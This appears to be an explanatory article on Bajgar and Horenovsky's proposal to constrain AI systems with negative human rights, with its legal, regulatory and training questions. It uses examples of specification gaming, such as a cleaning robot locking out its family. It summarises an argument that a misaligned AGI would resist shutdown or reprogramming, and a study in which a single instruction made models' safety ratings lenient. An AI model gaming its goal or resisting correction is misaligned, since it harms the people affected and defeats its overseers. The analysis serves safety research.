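# Ondrej Bajgar on negative human rights as a basis for AI safety

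## Who Ondrej Bajgar is and what problem the proposal addresses

Ondrej Bajgar is a Czech researcher in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing harm. He and the legal scholar Jan Horenovsky wrote *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (2022), which proposes that AI systems should respect a basic set of rights that most countries already protect, such as the rights to life and property. A court or a similar body would make the final decision on what violates those rights, and developers would train machines to predict its decisions. Bajgar has since worked on the related question of how a machine can infer people's preferences from their behavior.

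### Career and publications

Bajgar's first papers were about language, including reading comprehension (programs that answer questions about a passage of text), filling gaps in databases of facts, and dialogue systems. A 2018 paper is about how to evaluate the architecture of a learning system. An online index of his work, *Ondrej Bajgar*, has twelve entries from 2016 to 2025, two of them duplicates.

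By 2019 he had also written a working paper on safety, *Shared Safety Modules*. Bajgar and Horenovsky later cited it for the idea that private firms could sell a trained component that recognises risky behaviour across a class of AI systems. They compare this component to an automated lawyer. A household robot and a stock-trading program would probably need different modules, but the makers of household robots could share the cost of one.

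Bajgar began working on the rights proposal in the Research Scholars Programme at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre on large-scale risks to humanity. He thanks the programme in the paper's acknowledgements for letting him explore the ideas freely. He continued the work in Oxford's Department of Engineering Science, with support from a doctoral training centre in autonomous machines. DeepMind, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative also supported him during parts of the project.

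Horenovsky (Hořeňovský in Czech) has a background in law. His Charles University staff profile, *Hořeňovský, Jan*, lists a 2019 master's degree in the subject and research interests including AI, freedom of expression and social media regulation. He and Bajgar contributed equally to the paper and share first authorship. In *Jan Hořeňovský*, a Charles University interview he gave after publication, he said that the paper took about three years and was half legal and half technical. He added that writing for both audiences meant simplifying a good deal, which not every reviewer liked.

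The paper came out as a preprint in August 2022. Horenovsky presented versions of it in Hamburg in 2022 and in Paris in 2023, and the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published it in its track on AI and society in April 2023. An abstract reprint by Bajgar and Horenovsky (2024) followed at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence.

Since 2024, Bajgar's papers have dealt with inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring the reward someone is pursuing from their behavior. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* appeared in 2024. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) studies which situations a machine should ask a human to demonstrate. The most recent paper, *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026),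 includes experiments in which the system learns from the raw pixels of video games. It lists his affiliations as the University of Oxford and the Artificial Intelligence Center of the Czech Technical University in Prague.

### The specification problem

Anyone who builds an AI system has to state its goal, and the statement usually leaves out most of what the builder cares about. Bajgar and Horenovsky give the example of a system whose goal is to keep a house clean. It could do this by eliminating the inhabitants or by stopping them from entering. The stated goal allows both, though nobody who asks for a clean house wants either. The specification problem is how to state what an AI system should and should not do so that following the statement gives people what they want.

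Reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error, provides the vocabulary for making this exact. A *reward* is the number that a learning system's training maximises over time. A *policy* is a rule that says which action the system takes in each situation. If r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in situation s, then the value of a policy is the expected value of the sum

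r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …

where the discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Training searches for the policy with the highest value.

Suppose the cleaning system receives a reward of 1 for every hour the floor is clean and 0 otherwise, with γ = 0.9. A policy of sweeping up after the family might keep the floor clean nine hours in ten on average, which gives a value of 9. Locking the family out keeps the floor clean every hour, which gives 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Locking the family out therefore scores higher, even though the calculation worked correctly. AI researchers call this *specification gaming*, which means satisfying the letter of a stated goal while defeating its purpose.

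The damage done by an omission from a system's goal depends on what the system can do. The abstract of *Negative Human Rights as a Framework for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation*, a 2022 version of the proposal, describes a street-cleaning robot whose engineers make it more intelligent so that it will clean more efficiently. At first, it finds a shorter route through the city. Once it can consider more solutions, it may lock up the partying teenagers who make a mess at night, even though its goal hasn't changed. A robot that can only plan routes will never imprison anyone, however carelessly its owner words the goal, so a specification that was safe for years can become dangerous after an upgrade.

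Both robots are imaginary, but Bajgar and Horenovsky also discuss a technology already in use, recommender systems, which choose what a website shows each user. A recommender that maximises time on the site can do so by showing people things that interest them, but it might also steer them toward more extreme views, because people with extreme views are easier to predict. The evidence for this steering is limited. Bajgar and Horenovsky report it as a claim others have made, citing *Human Compatible*, a 2019 book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and offer no measurements of their own. They also expect such failures to do more harm as AI systems become more capable, possibly threatening the survival of humanity. This forecast rests on the same reasoning as the street-cleaning robot example.

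### Goals, side constraints and rights

A designer could try to fix the cleaning system by adding the missing instructions one at a time, such as not to lock people out, lock people in, or throw away their belongings. The list has no natural end, and the designer can add an instruction only after somebody has thought of the harm or seen it happen. Some AI safety researchers have therefore argued for teaching machines human values as a whole. But people disagree about values, so it is hard to write a law requiring every machine to have them.

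Bajgar and Horenovsky instead ask only how an AI system should not behave, leaving aside most of the question of how it should. They propose *side constraints*, which are limits on how a system may pursue its goal. In the house example, the goal is still cleanliness, and the side constraints are that the system must not harm anyone who comes in or damage their property. The goal ranks the possible policies, the side constraints rule some of them out, and the system should follow the best one that remains. Locking the family out may score 10 and sweeping 9, but the higher score doesn't matter once locking them out is forbidden.

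Separating goals from constraints is attractive mainly for regulators. Owners want AI systems for thousands of different purposes, and no government could sensibly prescribe them all. It could instead require every system to respect the same constraints and let owners choose the goals. Some systems would comply trivially because they have no means of hurting anyone, but Bajgar and Horenovsky do not regard that as a reason to exempt them. Developers of similar systems could also work together to build and test the safety mechanism. However, constraints alone do not make a machine useful. A cleaning robot that stands in a corner all day, for example, violates none of them. Somebody still has to specify the goal, and Bajgar's later work on inverse reinforcement learning is relevant to that task.

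Bajgar and Horenovsky base the content of the constraints on the legal distinction between negative and positive rights, which they trace to the jurist Georg Jellinek, writing in 1892. A *negative right* is a right not to be interfered with, such as the right to life, the right to property or the right not to be tortured. A *positive right* is a right to be provided with something, such as education or health care. Some rights have both aspects. A right to health care mainly obliges the state to provide treatment, but it also means that nobody should block a patient's way to the hospital, and this second duty could apply to a machine.

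Negative rights work well as side constraints because both are prohibitions. A machine can usually respect everyone's negative rights by doing nothing, but it has to act to provide schooling or medicine. The other reasons for choosing rights, chiefly the prospect of international agreement on them, are part of the legal argument.

### The proposal and its stated limits

Under the proposal, an international convention lists the negative rights that AI systems must respect. An adjudication system, meaning courts or commissions, decides what the list means in practice, and a behaviour complies with human rights if and only if that body would judge that it does. Since no court could examine every action of every machine in advance, developers train AI systems to predict the judgement and discard plans that risk a violation. Bajgar and Horenovsky say that their proposal only partly solves the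 specification problem and covers only civilian systems. They provide a framing for technical work rather than a working system, and in places they assume future AI that is good at predicting the effects of its own actions.

The proposal does not cover everything a machine should be prohibited from doing. Laws also protect fair competition and financial stability, which do not clearly fall under human rights, and a machine can be mildly offensive without violating anyone's rights. Bajgar and Horenovsky expect other rules to cover such cases. They think a simple device would not need a general understanding of rights, and that conventional safety engineering could suffice for existing products for some time. They are mainly concerned with later systems that act with little supervision in many kinds of situations.

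They exclude military and security uses because they aim for civilian systems to eliminate violations entirely, and a system built to use force could hardly meet that standard. For military and security systems, they suggest that an extended version of international humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict, might replace negative rights, but they leave the details to future work.

The assumption about prediction matters most. Bajgar and Horenovsky reason that some of the worst risks come from systems that can foresee the consequences of their actions, and that such systems should usually be able to foresee the consequences for people's rights as well. They hope that the two abilities will grow at roughly the same rate, but the abilities are different. A cleaning system could predict very accurately that a locked door keeps mud off the floor and still be poor at predicting that a court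 would call the locked door a violation. They expect testing to reveal when a system can't predict violations, and its developers would then have to take other precautions, so good tests matter as much as good predictions.

### The essay against narrow rules

Bajgar and Horenovsky made their case to a wider audience in the essay *Narrow Rules are not Enough*. Verfassungsblog, a website on constitutional law, published it on 11 August 2022 as part of a debate on law and longtermism, the view that effects on the distant future should weigh heavily in present decisions.

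Bajgar and Horenovsky argue that lawmakers often regulate a technology after it has done some damage, when they can see what to prohibit. This works if the damage is small enough to absorb and slow enough to study. As AI systems become more capable and widespread, they expect harms that may be too large and too fast for this approach. Lawmakers could try to write detailed rules in advance, but people are bad at foreseeing harms that precisely. The rules therefore have to be general, and Bajgar and Horenovsky add that they need legal force. They would place a direct legal obligation on the producers of autonomous AI systems to prevent violations of negative human rights, with liability when violations occur.

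They want to keep specific rules, because companies need them to know which precautions to take. Human rights would apply in cases that no specific rule covers. They also consider harm that begins with a user's decision. For sufficiently powerful systems, the law could require a mechanism that prevents human rights violations whatever the user wants. Where that is impractical, the producer would have to explain the risk in the operating instructions, and the user could then take on the legal responsibility.

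One difficulty is that a court, like a legislature, has to wait for a new kind of harm to occur before it can apply a general principle to it. A general duty still gives a company a legal reason to look for dangers in advance, including those a narrow rule would omit, because the company will be liable for them too. That reason is weaker if the company can't predict what a court would decide, or if the harm leaves no one able to sue. For the gravest risks that Bajgar and Horenovsky mention, those to humanity's survival, liability would come too late to be of any use, and prevention would depend on the safety mechanism inside the machine.

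The Verfassungsblog essay concedes that most violations of human rights by an AI system would already be illegal, usually under some more specific law. Horenovsky went further in the interview with Charles University, saying that consumer protection and data protection law already govern AI in many areas and that new draft laws often duplicate them needlessly. His example was a ban on public authorities using AI for mass surveillance, which he thought the Czech Charter of Fundamental Rights and Freedoms already provides for. So the general duty would matter mainly for harms unlike anything in current legal practice, where a court's decision is hardest to predict.

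## Why negative human rights, and who would interpret them

Bajgar and Horenovsky's legal argument has four premises. AI systems need general principles, because specific rules miss harms that nobody foresaw. Binding international regulation needs principles that many countries already accept. Many countries accept a core of negative rights, but not human values as a whole. And courts can turn those abstract rights into decisions about particular behaviour.

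### General principles with wide support

Criminal codes protected life, bodily safety and property long before anyone spoke of human rights, mostly by defining offences precisely. Bajgar and Horenovsky think the interests these laws protect are a better guide to situations no legislator imagined. For example, a rule against locking people in does not cover a robot that traps people by removing the stairs, but a right to liberty covers both.

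Engineers could object that narrow methods, such as those for reducing gender bias, work better than any general principle. Bajgar and Horenovsky largely agree. They want the general principle only for cases that the narrow methods don't cover, just as they want it only for cases that narrow laws don't cover.

The principles need wide support because an AI system can harm people far from the country that regulates its developer. Published AI principles often agree, but binding agreement is rarer. Bajgar and Horenovsky cite a 2019 review of 84 published lists of AI principles, of which 60 included avoiding harm and 47 included privacy, but they complain that almost none explain what the terms mean or how to apply them. Hoxtell (2025) notes in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* that the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has documented more than 1,300 AI policies,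 and that the vast majority are not binding.

Bajgar and Horenovsky argue that principles every government accepts can still protect people, because practically all countries protect life, physical integrity and property to some extent, and have courts and police to enforce the protection. Their proposal could also start with the European Union or a single state, and other countries could join later, as countries outside the OECD did with its non-binding AI principles.

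### How much countries agree on

People can support the same rights for different reasons. The philosopher John Rawls described an *overlapping consensus*, in which people with different religious or moral doctrines support the same political principles, each for reasons from their own doctrine. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein's *incompletely theorized agreements* require even less, because the participants agree on what should happen in practice and leave the underlying theory unsettled. For example, a religious believer and a utilitarian could both sign a convention that forbids machines to kill. The believer might do so because life is sacred, and the utilitarian because killing causes suffering and lost happiness.

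Bajgar and Horenovsky rely on this kind of agreement and make no moral argument of their own for human rights. They can therefore answer philosophers such as Alasdair MacIntyre, who question whether human rights make sense as a moral concept, by saying that they use rights as a practical legal instrument. They consider a similar agreement on all human values unrealistic, partly because nobody has defined those values precisely.

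Bajgar and Horenovsky support their claim of a consensus on rights largely with legal texts, including the Chinese constitution, the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights and the American Convention on Human Rights. Such texts are weak evidence of practice, since a constitution can guarantee free speech while the government imprisons its critics. Bajgar and Horenovsky concede that there may be no complete consensus on protecting citizens from their own states, but they think agreement on AI will be easier because even an authoritarian government does not want dangerous machines violating rights in its streets.

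This is convincing for accidents and for machines that serve private owners, since no government gains from a delivery robot that runs over pedestrians. It is less convincing when the government operates the machine, because a state that uses AI to censor its critics wants the violation to happen. The proposal avoids part of this conflict by leaving out military and security uses, but civilian agencies can also censor and spy. The consensus therefore looks strongest for life, security of the person, property and freedom from torture, which Bajgar and Horenovsky consider almost certain to be on the list. It is much less certain for speech and privacy.

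### What courts would add

Nobody can work out from the words "right to liberty" alone whether a cleaning robot may close a particular door. Bajgar and Horenovsky therefore define compliance by how a particular adjudication system would judge the behaviour, whether real or hypothetical. They relate this definition to legal realism, which studies law as courts actually practise it. Company lawyers similarly predict what a court would decide when they advise on whether a plan is legal.

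A court usually has to answer three questions: which rights are relevant, whether the conduct interferes with them, and whether the law permits the interference. Its final decision is always yes or no. If a robot locks a family out to keep the floor clean, their right to property is relevant, the locked door interferes with it, and keeping the floor clean doesn't legally justify the interference. If the robot locks the door because of a gas leak, the first two answers stay the same, but the law might permit the interference. In the Verfassungsblog essay, Bajgar and Horenovsky use the European Court of Human Rights as their example. The convention it applies is about as abstract as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, but the court's decisions give it a concrete meaning.

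The political theorist Richard Bellamy complained in 2007 that drafters keep charters of rights abstract to win agreement, and so leave open what the rights cover and how they interact. People who all condemn murder can still disagree about how to interpret a right against it. Bajgar and Horenovsky quote this complaint in support of relying on courts. Bellamy himself, in *Political Constitutionalism*, favours settling such disagreements through democratic politics.

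The complaint is also a problem for the claim of consensus. If countries agree on a right only because its wording is vague, they will disagree again once a court makes it precise. They would have to accept the court as well as the list of rights, which is a much larger concession.

Defining compliance by what judges would decide also means that the judges cannot be wrong about it, so a cruel practice complies if they approve it. Bajgar and Horenovsky want later judges and legislators to be able to overrule obsolete decisions, so that the system does not lock in today's values, as a nineteenth-century system might have locked in the values of its time. But until a decision is overruled, machines that accurately predict the judges will repeat their mistakes.

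### How judges settle conflicts between rights

Most human rights are what legal theorists call *principles*, which judges weigh against each other when they conflict. Bajgar and Horenovsky give the example of free speech and privacy. Suppose a newspaper's AI system drafts an article about a politician's illness. Free speech favours publishing it, privacy favours withholding it, and neither right always wins. A judge would apply a proportionality test, which compares the harm to one interest with the benefit to the other, and the result would depend on facts such as whether the illness affects the politician's work. A machine would have to learn from many cases how to weigh the two rights.

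Judges apply legal *rules*, by contrast, without weighing them. For example, one rule forbids killing, but a more specific rule permits it in self-defence. The more specific rule prevails when its conditions hold, so a person who kills in self-defence has not broken the law. In other conflicts between rules, the later one usually prevails.

The right not to be tortured is also a rule, and under European and international human rights law it is *absolute*, meaning no other right or public interest can justify torture. Most other rights are *qualified*, so the law allows restrictions under certain conditions. For example, a state may limit free speech to protect national security. Bajgar and Horenovsky want the law to define such exceptions in advance, or a legitimate public authority to decide on them, rather than let a machine invent its own. Otherwise the right prevails, even over what the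 machine's owner wants it to do.

### Why rights would bind companies and machines

Human rights law developed mainly to protect citizens from the state, not from things like household robots. Bajgar and Horenovsky point out that in some countries, mostly in Europe, constitutional rights already have *horizontal effect*, meaning they can also apply directly between private parties. Criminal law protects many of the same interests against anyone, and the Verfassungsblog essay therefore describes part of what they want as "generalised criminal law".

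Existing human rights law may also have gaps to fill. Bajgar and Horenovsky cite a 2018 article by the legal scholar Amanda McAllister, who argues that international prohibitions on torture could, in some circumstances, not cover torture by an AI system.

A machine cannot pay damages, so legal liability would fall on its manufacturer or operator. The machine would have duties only in the sense that its makers had built the limits into it.

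### The convention, the courts and the private firms

Governments would agree on the list of rights in an international convention, probably under the United Nations, with advice from industry and academia. They would also need a way to amend it, for instance to add the right to mental security that Stuart Russell has suggested, which would include a right not to be lied to by AI systems. Bajgar and Horenovsky would allow later protections for animals or even digital minds, but only once countries agree on them, so the list would leave out anyone whose interests most governments do not yet recognise.

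Suppose a Czech company sells a cleaning robot that locks a tenant out. The tenant would sue in a Czech court, perhaps a specialised one, because enforcement against private firms depends mainly on national legal systems. If the case raised a new question of principle, the court could ask an international agency for guidance, much as national courts ask the European Court of Justice for preliminary rulings. The dispute would move to the international level if the Czech state seemed to be failing to protect people from such robots.

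The agency would monitor risks and have its own hierarchy of commissions to decide cases. It could draw on the experience of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. The commissions would seek a common approach on some questions. On others, they would leave national bodies a *margin of appreciation*, meaning room to decide according to local values.

A machine that works in several countries would then face several interpretations. Bajgar and Horenovsky suggest that it should avoid anything that any part of the system might call a violation. This works well for physical harm, but it could fail when rights conflict. One country's courts might treat deleting a post as a violation of free speech, while another's might treat leaving it online as a violation of privacy. Doing nothing would leave the post online, so the machine would have to follow different rules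 in different places.

Only a small minority of behaviours would reach a court, so private firms would do most of the interpretation by supplying training data and ready-made safety modules, writing technical standards and auditing products. Bajgar and Horenovsky compare these firms to law firms, but a firm that sells safety modules has a commercial reason to make them lenient, since a strict module blocks more of what the customer wants to do. Bajgar and Horenovsky therefore call for strict regulation of the firms and continued government monitoring of the AI systems.

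### The Framework Convention on AI

The closest existing counterpart to the proposal is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law, which the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature in September 2024. The Council, which has 46 member states and is separate from the European Union, also produced the European Convention on Human Rights. The treaty is the first binding international agreement on AI, but it differs from the proposal in whom it binds and who interprets it.

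The treaty binds the states that join it. They must apply it to AI activities by public authorities and by private actors working for those authorities. They must also address the risks from other private activities, but can choose how. States need not apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security, and it does not cover national defence. Research on systems not yet available for use is also exempt, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

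The Framework Convention has no court of its own. States that disagree about its meaning must negotiate or find another peaceful solution, and a conference of the member states can make recommendations on interpretation. Each state sets up its own oversight body. The European Court of Human Rights can hear complaints against the states under its jurisdiction, but only under the older European Convention. The Framework Convention therefore lacks the central element of Bajgar and Horenovsky's definition, an adjudication system whose judgement decides what complies. It would also be hard to update, because an amendment takes effect only after every party has accepted it.

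The treaty is not yet in force. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty register, lists 21 signatories, including the United States, Japan and Uruguay. Only the European Union has ratified it, on 15 May 2026. To enter into force, the treaty must be ratified by five signatories, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member state, so at least four more signatories must ratify it, three of them member states.

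In Hoxtell's account of the negotiations, the European Commission wanted the treaty to cover private companies unless a state chose to exempt them. The United States, supported by Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, would accept binding rules only for public uses of AI, and its position prevailed. On national security, the United States wanted broader coverage, partly so that governments with poor human rights records could not join without accepting limits, but the EU's member states insisted on an exemption and got one. China took no part in the negotiations.

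The wording on repression also became milder. One preamble option in an earlier Council of Europe draft condemned the "documented and ongoing use" of AI by some states for repressive purposes. The final preamble opposes repressive uses without attributing them to any state. According to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*, the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly regretted that the treaty does not cover public and private actors equally.

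Bajgar and Horenovsky warned that governments might weaken the protections during negotiation, and that preventing this might take exceptional diplomatic effort. The Framework Convention supports the warning, because even its participants, most of them like-minded democracies, would not agree to the direct obligations on companies that the proposal needs. Its 21 signatures show that governments in several parts of the world will accept human rights as the basis of an AI treaty, although signing commits them to little without ratification. Starting with a regional law looks more realistic. The EU has declared that it will apply the treaty's principles to private companies through its own AI Act, which already regulates them.

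### Political and ethical objections

A strong adjudication system could also have too much power. Critics of judicial activism argue that judges sometimes make policy that elected politicians should make. The danger would be greater here because developers would retrain their machines to follow a new ruling, so one decision could change the behaviour of millions of products. Bajgar and Horenovsky would limit the judges through checks and balances, local decision-making and the margin of appreciation. They leave it to legal research to answer the wider question of whether courts are good for human rights.

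Utilitarians, who judge actions by the total well-being they produce, could object that any constraint prevents some beneficial actions. Bajgar and Horenovsky reply that few acceptable ethical theories recommend a future full of rights violations, so the loss should be small. They add that the same constraints would restrain systems with worse goals. In an invented example, 95 of 100 AI systems would each produce 100 units of well-being, and the constraints reduce that by one unit each. The other five would each destroy 100 units without the constraints and do no harm with them. The constraints therefore lose 95 units and save 500. A utilitarian can thus support constraints on every system without believing that they improve the best ones. The argument fails if harmful systems are very rare or if the constraints do not restrain them.

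A minimum standard could also come to replace higher ambitions. Companies might do everything human rights allow and regard the result as safe and beneficial. Bajgar and Horenovsky acknowledge that such a world could still be far worse than what AI makes possible. They intend the standard to limit how bad the future can become, and rely on other research to make it good.

Some harms come from the combined actions of many systems. Thousands of trading programs might cause a financial crash even if each acts lawfully and violates no one's rights. The machines and the judges may both be unable to predict such effects. Bajgar and Horenovsky say their proposal offers only limited protection against them. It deals better with harm that a single system foresees and causes in pursuit of its goal.

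### Following the law in general

Bajgar and Horenovsky note that much of their framework could apply to AI that respects the law in general, including laws that have little to do with human rights. But laws differ much more between countries than the basic rights do, and some are unjust. A machine that followed every law of a repressive state would help repress people. Under the rights proposal, the protected rights would take precedence over other rules by default. If a law seemed to conflict with them, the machine would ask a human or refrain from acting.

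Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, doubt that legal duties alone could restrain the most capable systems. They consider artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and assume that such a system may have goals its makers did not intend. The company that owns it would then want to switch it off or reprogram it, and the system would have a reason to resist. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by disabling the other, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off at peace. A legal penalty hardly changes this, because the system already expects its owner to switch it off.

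Salib and Goldstein would instead give AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Trade with people could then become worth more to the systems than conflict. Salib and Goldstein think the law could impose enforceable duties on AI systems only after granting them these rights.

Under Bajgar and Horenovsky's proposal, the law would put pressure on the company, and the company would train the machine to make avoiding violations part of its own goal. A machine with that goal would have no reason to fight over it, so the proposal does not depend on deterring the machine. Salib and Goldstein's argument applies when the training fails, and they say that nobody yet knows how to reliably give AI systems the intended goals. The dispute is therefore more about whether developers can train a machine to respect rights than about law.

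## How a machine could be trained to respect rights

A machine that respects rights has to recognise when a plan risks violating them, and avoid that plan even if it serves the machine's goal well. Bajgar and Horenovsky treat recognition as an ordinary machine learning task. A program learns from examples to take a plan and its circumstances and produce a number expressing how serious a violation the adjudication system would be likely to find.

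### From a plan to a penalty

Before the cleaning robot acts, it estimates the state of its surroundings, such as where the family is and which doors are open, and has a series of actions it could take. A component called the *recogniser* uses both to predict what the actions would lead to, how likely a court would be to find a rights violation, and how serious the violation would be. Multiplying the likelihood by the seriousness gives the expected rights penalty. For example, a 50% chance of a violation scored at 1,000 points for seriousness gives an expected penalty of 500 points.

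The robot discards any plan whose expected penalty is above a fixed threshold. For the remaining plans, it subtracts the expected penalty from the expected reward, so it still chooses the safer of two equally useful plans. The threshold has to be above zero because almost every action carries a tiny risk, and a robot that accepted none could do almost nothing. Bajgar and Horenovsky point out that people accept such risks from other machines. Road crashes in the United States killed about 37,000 people in 2018, or roughly 1.3 for every 10,000 registered vehicles. They think advanced AI systems might achieve far lower rates.

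Penalties rise with severity, so a risk of cutting off someone's little finger carries a smaller penalty than the same risk of killing them. Even torture gets a finite penalty, although the law prohibits it without exception. If the penalty were infinite, every plan with any chance of leading to torture would be equally unacceptable, and the robot could not compare those plans.

If the robot's sensors can't show whether anyone is standing in the doorway, the recogniser should block the action until its makers improve the sensors.

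### One recogniser or a shared one

Developers could build a recogniser for a single system, using that system's internal signals as input. This is fairly easy to set up, because every system has such signals. But the signals are specific to that system, so each new design would need its own recogniser and training data.

A shared recogniser would instead read a plain-language description of the plan, much as a court reads the documents in a case. Many developers could then pay for one well-tested product. However, something has to translate the robot's internal signals into words, and the translation may leave out the fact that matters. For example, "Secure the entrance until the floor is dry" accurately describes locking the family out, but it doesn't mention the family. Court documents have a similar weakness, since judges often state the facts in a way that favours their decision. Bajgar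 and Horenovsky suggest that a system could write both the case for the prosecution and the case for the defence. They expect compromises between the two designs, such as the shared safety modules that Bajgar described in 2019.

### What the recogniser would learn from

No single source of training data would be enough, so the recogniser would combine several.

| Source | What it offers | Main weakness |
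|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Supervisors rate what the system does or proposes | People cannot rate enough behaviour |
| Case law | Descriptions of conduct, each with a court's decision | Few cases resemble what AI systems do, and old rulings contain old biases |
| Statutes | Explicit standards that lawmakers can change | The wording is too abstract without cases to give it meaning |
| Formal limits | Exact constraints, such as a minimum distance from people | They rarely capture the full meaning of a right |
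| Observed behaviour | Evidence of what people avoid while pursuing their goals | People avoid many things for reasons unrelated to rights |
| Large collections of text | Broad knowledge of concepts and situations | Text alone does not connect words to events in the world |

Some of these approaches make up for each other's weaknesses. Cases give meaning to abstract statutes, while a recogniser that reads the statutes is easier to update when the law changes. Supervisors can rate hypothetical behaviour, so the system can learn about violations without anyone suffering one. Learning from observed behaviour would use inverse reinforcement learning.

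Bajgar and Horenovsky also suggest that legal penalties could help teach the system how severe different violations are. In *How Much is a Human Right Worth?*, Pu, Gonzalez-Salzberg and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea by collecting 14,575 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights and having programs predict how much the court awarded for suffering and other intangible harm. The best program was off by about €9,900 on average, only 10% better than always guessing the median award. GPT-5.4, a language model from OpenAI, was off by about €25,400 when it received no guidance on how to reason. In a case with 195 applicants, the court awarded €7,500, but another language model predicted €1.5 million, apparently by multiplying a sum by the number of people.

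The test was deliberately hard, because the programs could not see the applicants' claims or the court's reasoning about compensation. With that information, the error of two programs roughly halved, but a robot assessing its own plan wouldn't have it. The awards are also a doubtful measure of severity, since the court sometimes awards nothing, for legal reasons unrelated to how much someone suffered.

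### How well language models judge rights

Bajgar and Horenovsky tried out GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, for their 2022 paper. They described a recommender that had to maximise clicks and a plan to make its users more predictable by showing them conspiracy videos, then asked whether the plan violated the spirit of human rights. GPT-3 generated an answer describing the plan as manipulation and a violation of freedom of thought.

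They offer this as an illustration and say that the ability was not robust. The prompt also made the task easier than it would be in practice. It included the videos' effects on users, which a real recommender would have to predict, and a question about which rights were relevant, which hints at a violation.

Predicting what an actual court will decide is harder. According to *The Judge Variable* (2025), a 2016 program reached 79% accuracy on 584 cases from the European Court of Human Rights, which had found violations in half of them. Other researchers got lower accuracy with similar methods on larger datasets, though neural networks reached up to 82% on 11,000 cases in 2019. Critics objected that the 2016 program used documents the court released together with its decision, so it wasn't predicting anything in advance.

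Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, gave GPT-5.4 the facts of recent cases on freedom of expression. The model predicted 77% to 82% of the rulings correctly, depending on the instructions. But the court had found a violation in 77% of the cases, so the best result was only one case out of 22 better than always answering "violation".

Law students rated the model's reasoning fairly highly, but better reasoning was not associated with more accurate predictions. In one case, a Turkish prison had withheld photocopies and printouts sent to a prisoner. The court accepted this because staff could not reasonably check large numbers of pages for hidden messages, a practical point absent from the model's analysis. The study is small and covers one model and one right, but a recogniser would have to learn to weigh most rights against practical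 needs.

Language models do better when they only have to classify a text. In *UDHRBench*, Raad, Morssy and colleagues (2026) put 1,124 questions about human rights to four chatbots. Two of the researchers labelled the answers, and other language models then judged them. The strongest judge, OpenAI's small GPT-4o-mini, missed 12% of the answers labelled as contrary to human rights and wrongly flagged 10% of the acceptable ones. This is impressive for a cheap model given only four examples, but a safety mechanism needs far lower error rates.

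The models disagreed much more about 711 borderline answers. GPT-4o-mini classed 62% of them as contrary to human rights, while the Qatari model Fanar classed 91% as acceptable under the same instructions. The labels are also open to dispute. For example, the researchers marked an answer as a failure if it supported detaining someone who had made credible public death threats, but such threats are a crime in many countries, and a court might well allow the detention.

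The failed answers rarely rejected a right openly. They usually gave plausible reasons, such as efficiency or managing risk. This matters for a shared recogniser because a harmful plan could come with an equally plausible justification.

A recogniser built from a language model may also change its standards with the wording. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) had models rate their support for government actions that limited rights, from 1 (strongly reject) to 5 (strongly endorse). GPT-3.5 averaged 2.8 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi for the same scenarios. An instruction to defend government authority raised the score of Google's Gemma 3 from 2.3 to almost 5, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 stayed at 2.4. With some models, a firm could make its safety module more lenient by adding a single sentence of instruction.

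Both studies also found weak protection of property, one of the core rights in the proposal. Samway and colleagues found that property was among the rights models limited most readily, and Raad and colleagues found that it had the highest failure rate.

These models are better at identifying the relevant law than at applying it. In a pilot test reported in *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (Thais, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026), three leading models picked the relevant legal rule 72% to 77% of the time, but identified the kind of failure or breached obligation only 47% to 71% of the time, depending on the model and the question. The test covers the right to water, which is largely a positive right and so mostly outside the proposal.

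### How large the penalty should be

Only the size of the penalty relative to the reward matters, because doubling both would leave the same plan on top. Let R_max be the most reward the system can get from its task. For a right that the system should respect "with probability at least p", Bajgar and Horenovsky set the penalty in the journal version at

−R_max / p

Taken literally, this would protect almost nobody. The following calculation, which is not in their paper, shows why. Suppose a plan earns R_max and violates the right with probability q, while doing nothing earns 0. If the penalty for a violation has size P, the plan is worth

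R_max − qP

The system therefore avoids the plan only if q is greater than R_max/P. Substituting P = R_max/p gives q > p, so the penalty deters only plans whose probability of violation is above p. This means that p has to be the risk the designer tolerates, not the probability that the system respects the right.

Suppose R_max is 100 and the designer wants the system to respect the right 99.9% of the time. Using p = 0.999 gives a penalty of about 100. A plan with the maximum reward and a 50% chance of a violation would still be worth about 50, so the system would choose it over doing nothing. Using the tolerated risk, p = 0.001, gives a penalty of 100,000, and the same plan is worth −49,900. The error seems to be in the wording, since the formula works when p is the tolerated risk.

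The corrected penalty is stricter when the system has a good safe alternative. If a safe plan earns 90, a risky one can earn at most 10 more, so a penalty of 100,000 deters the system from choosing the risky plan once the risk is above 1 in 10,000.

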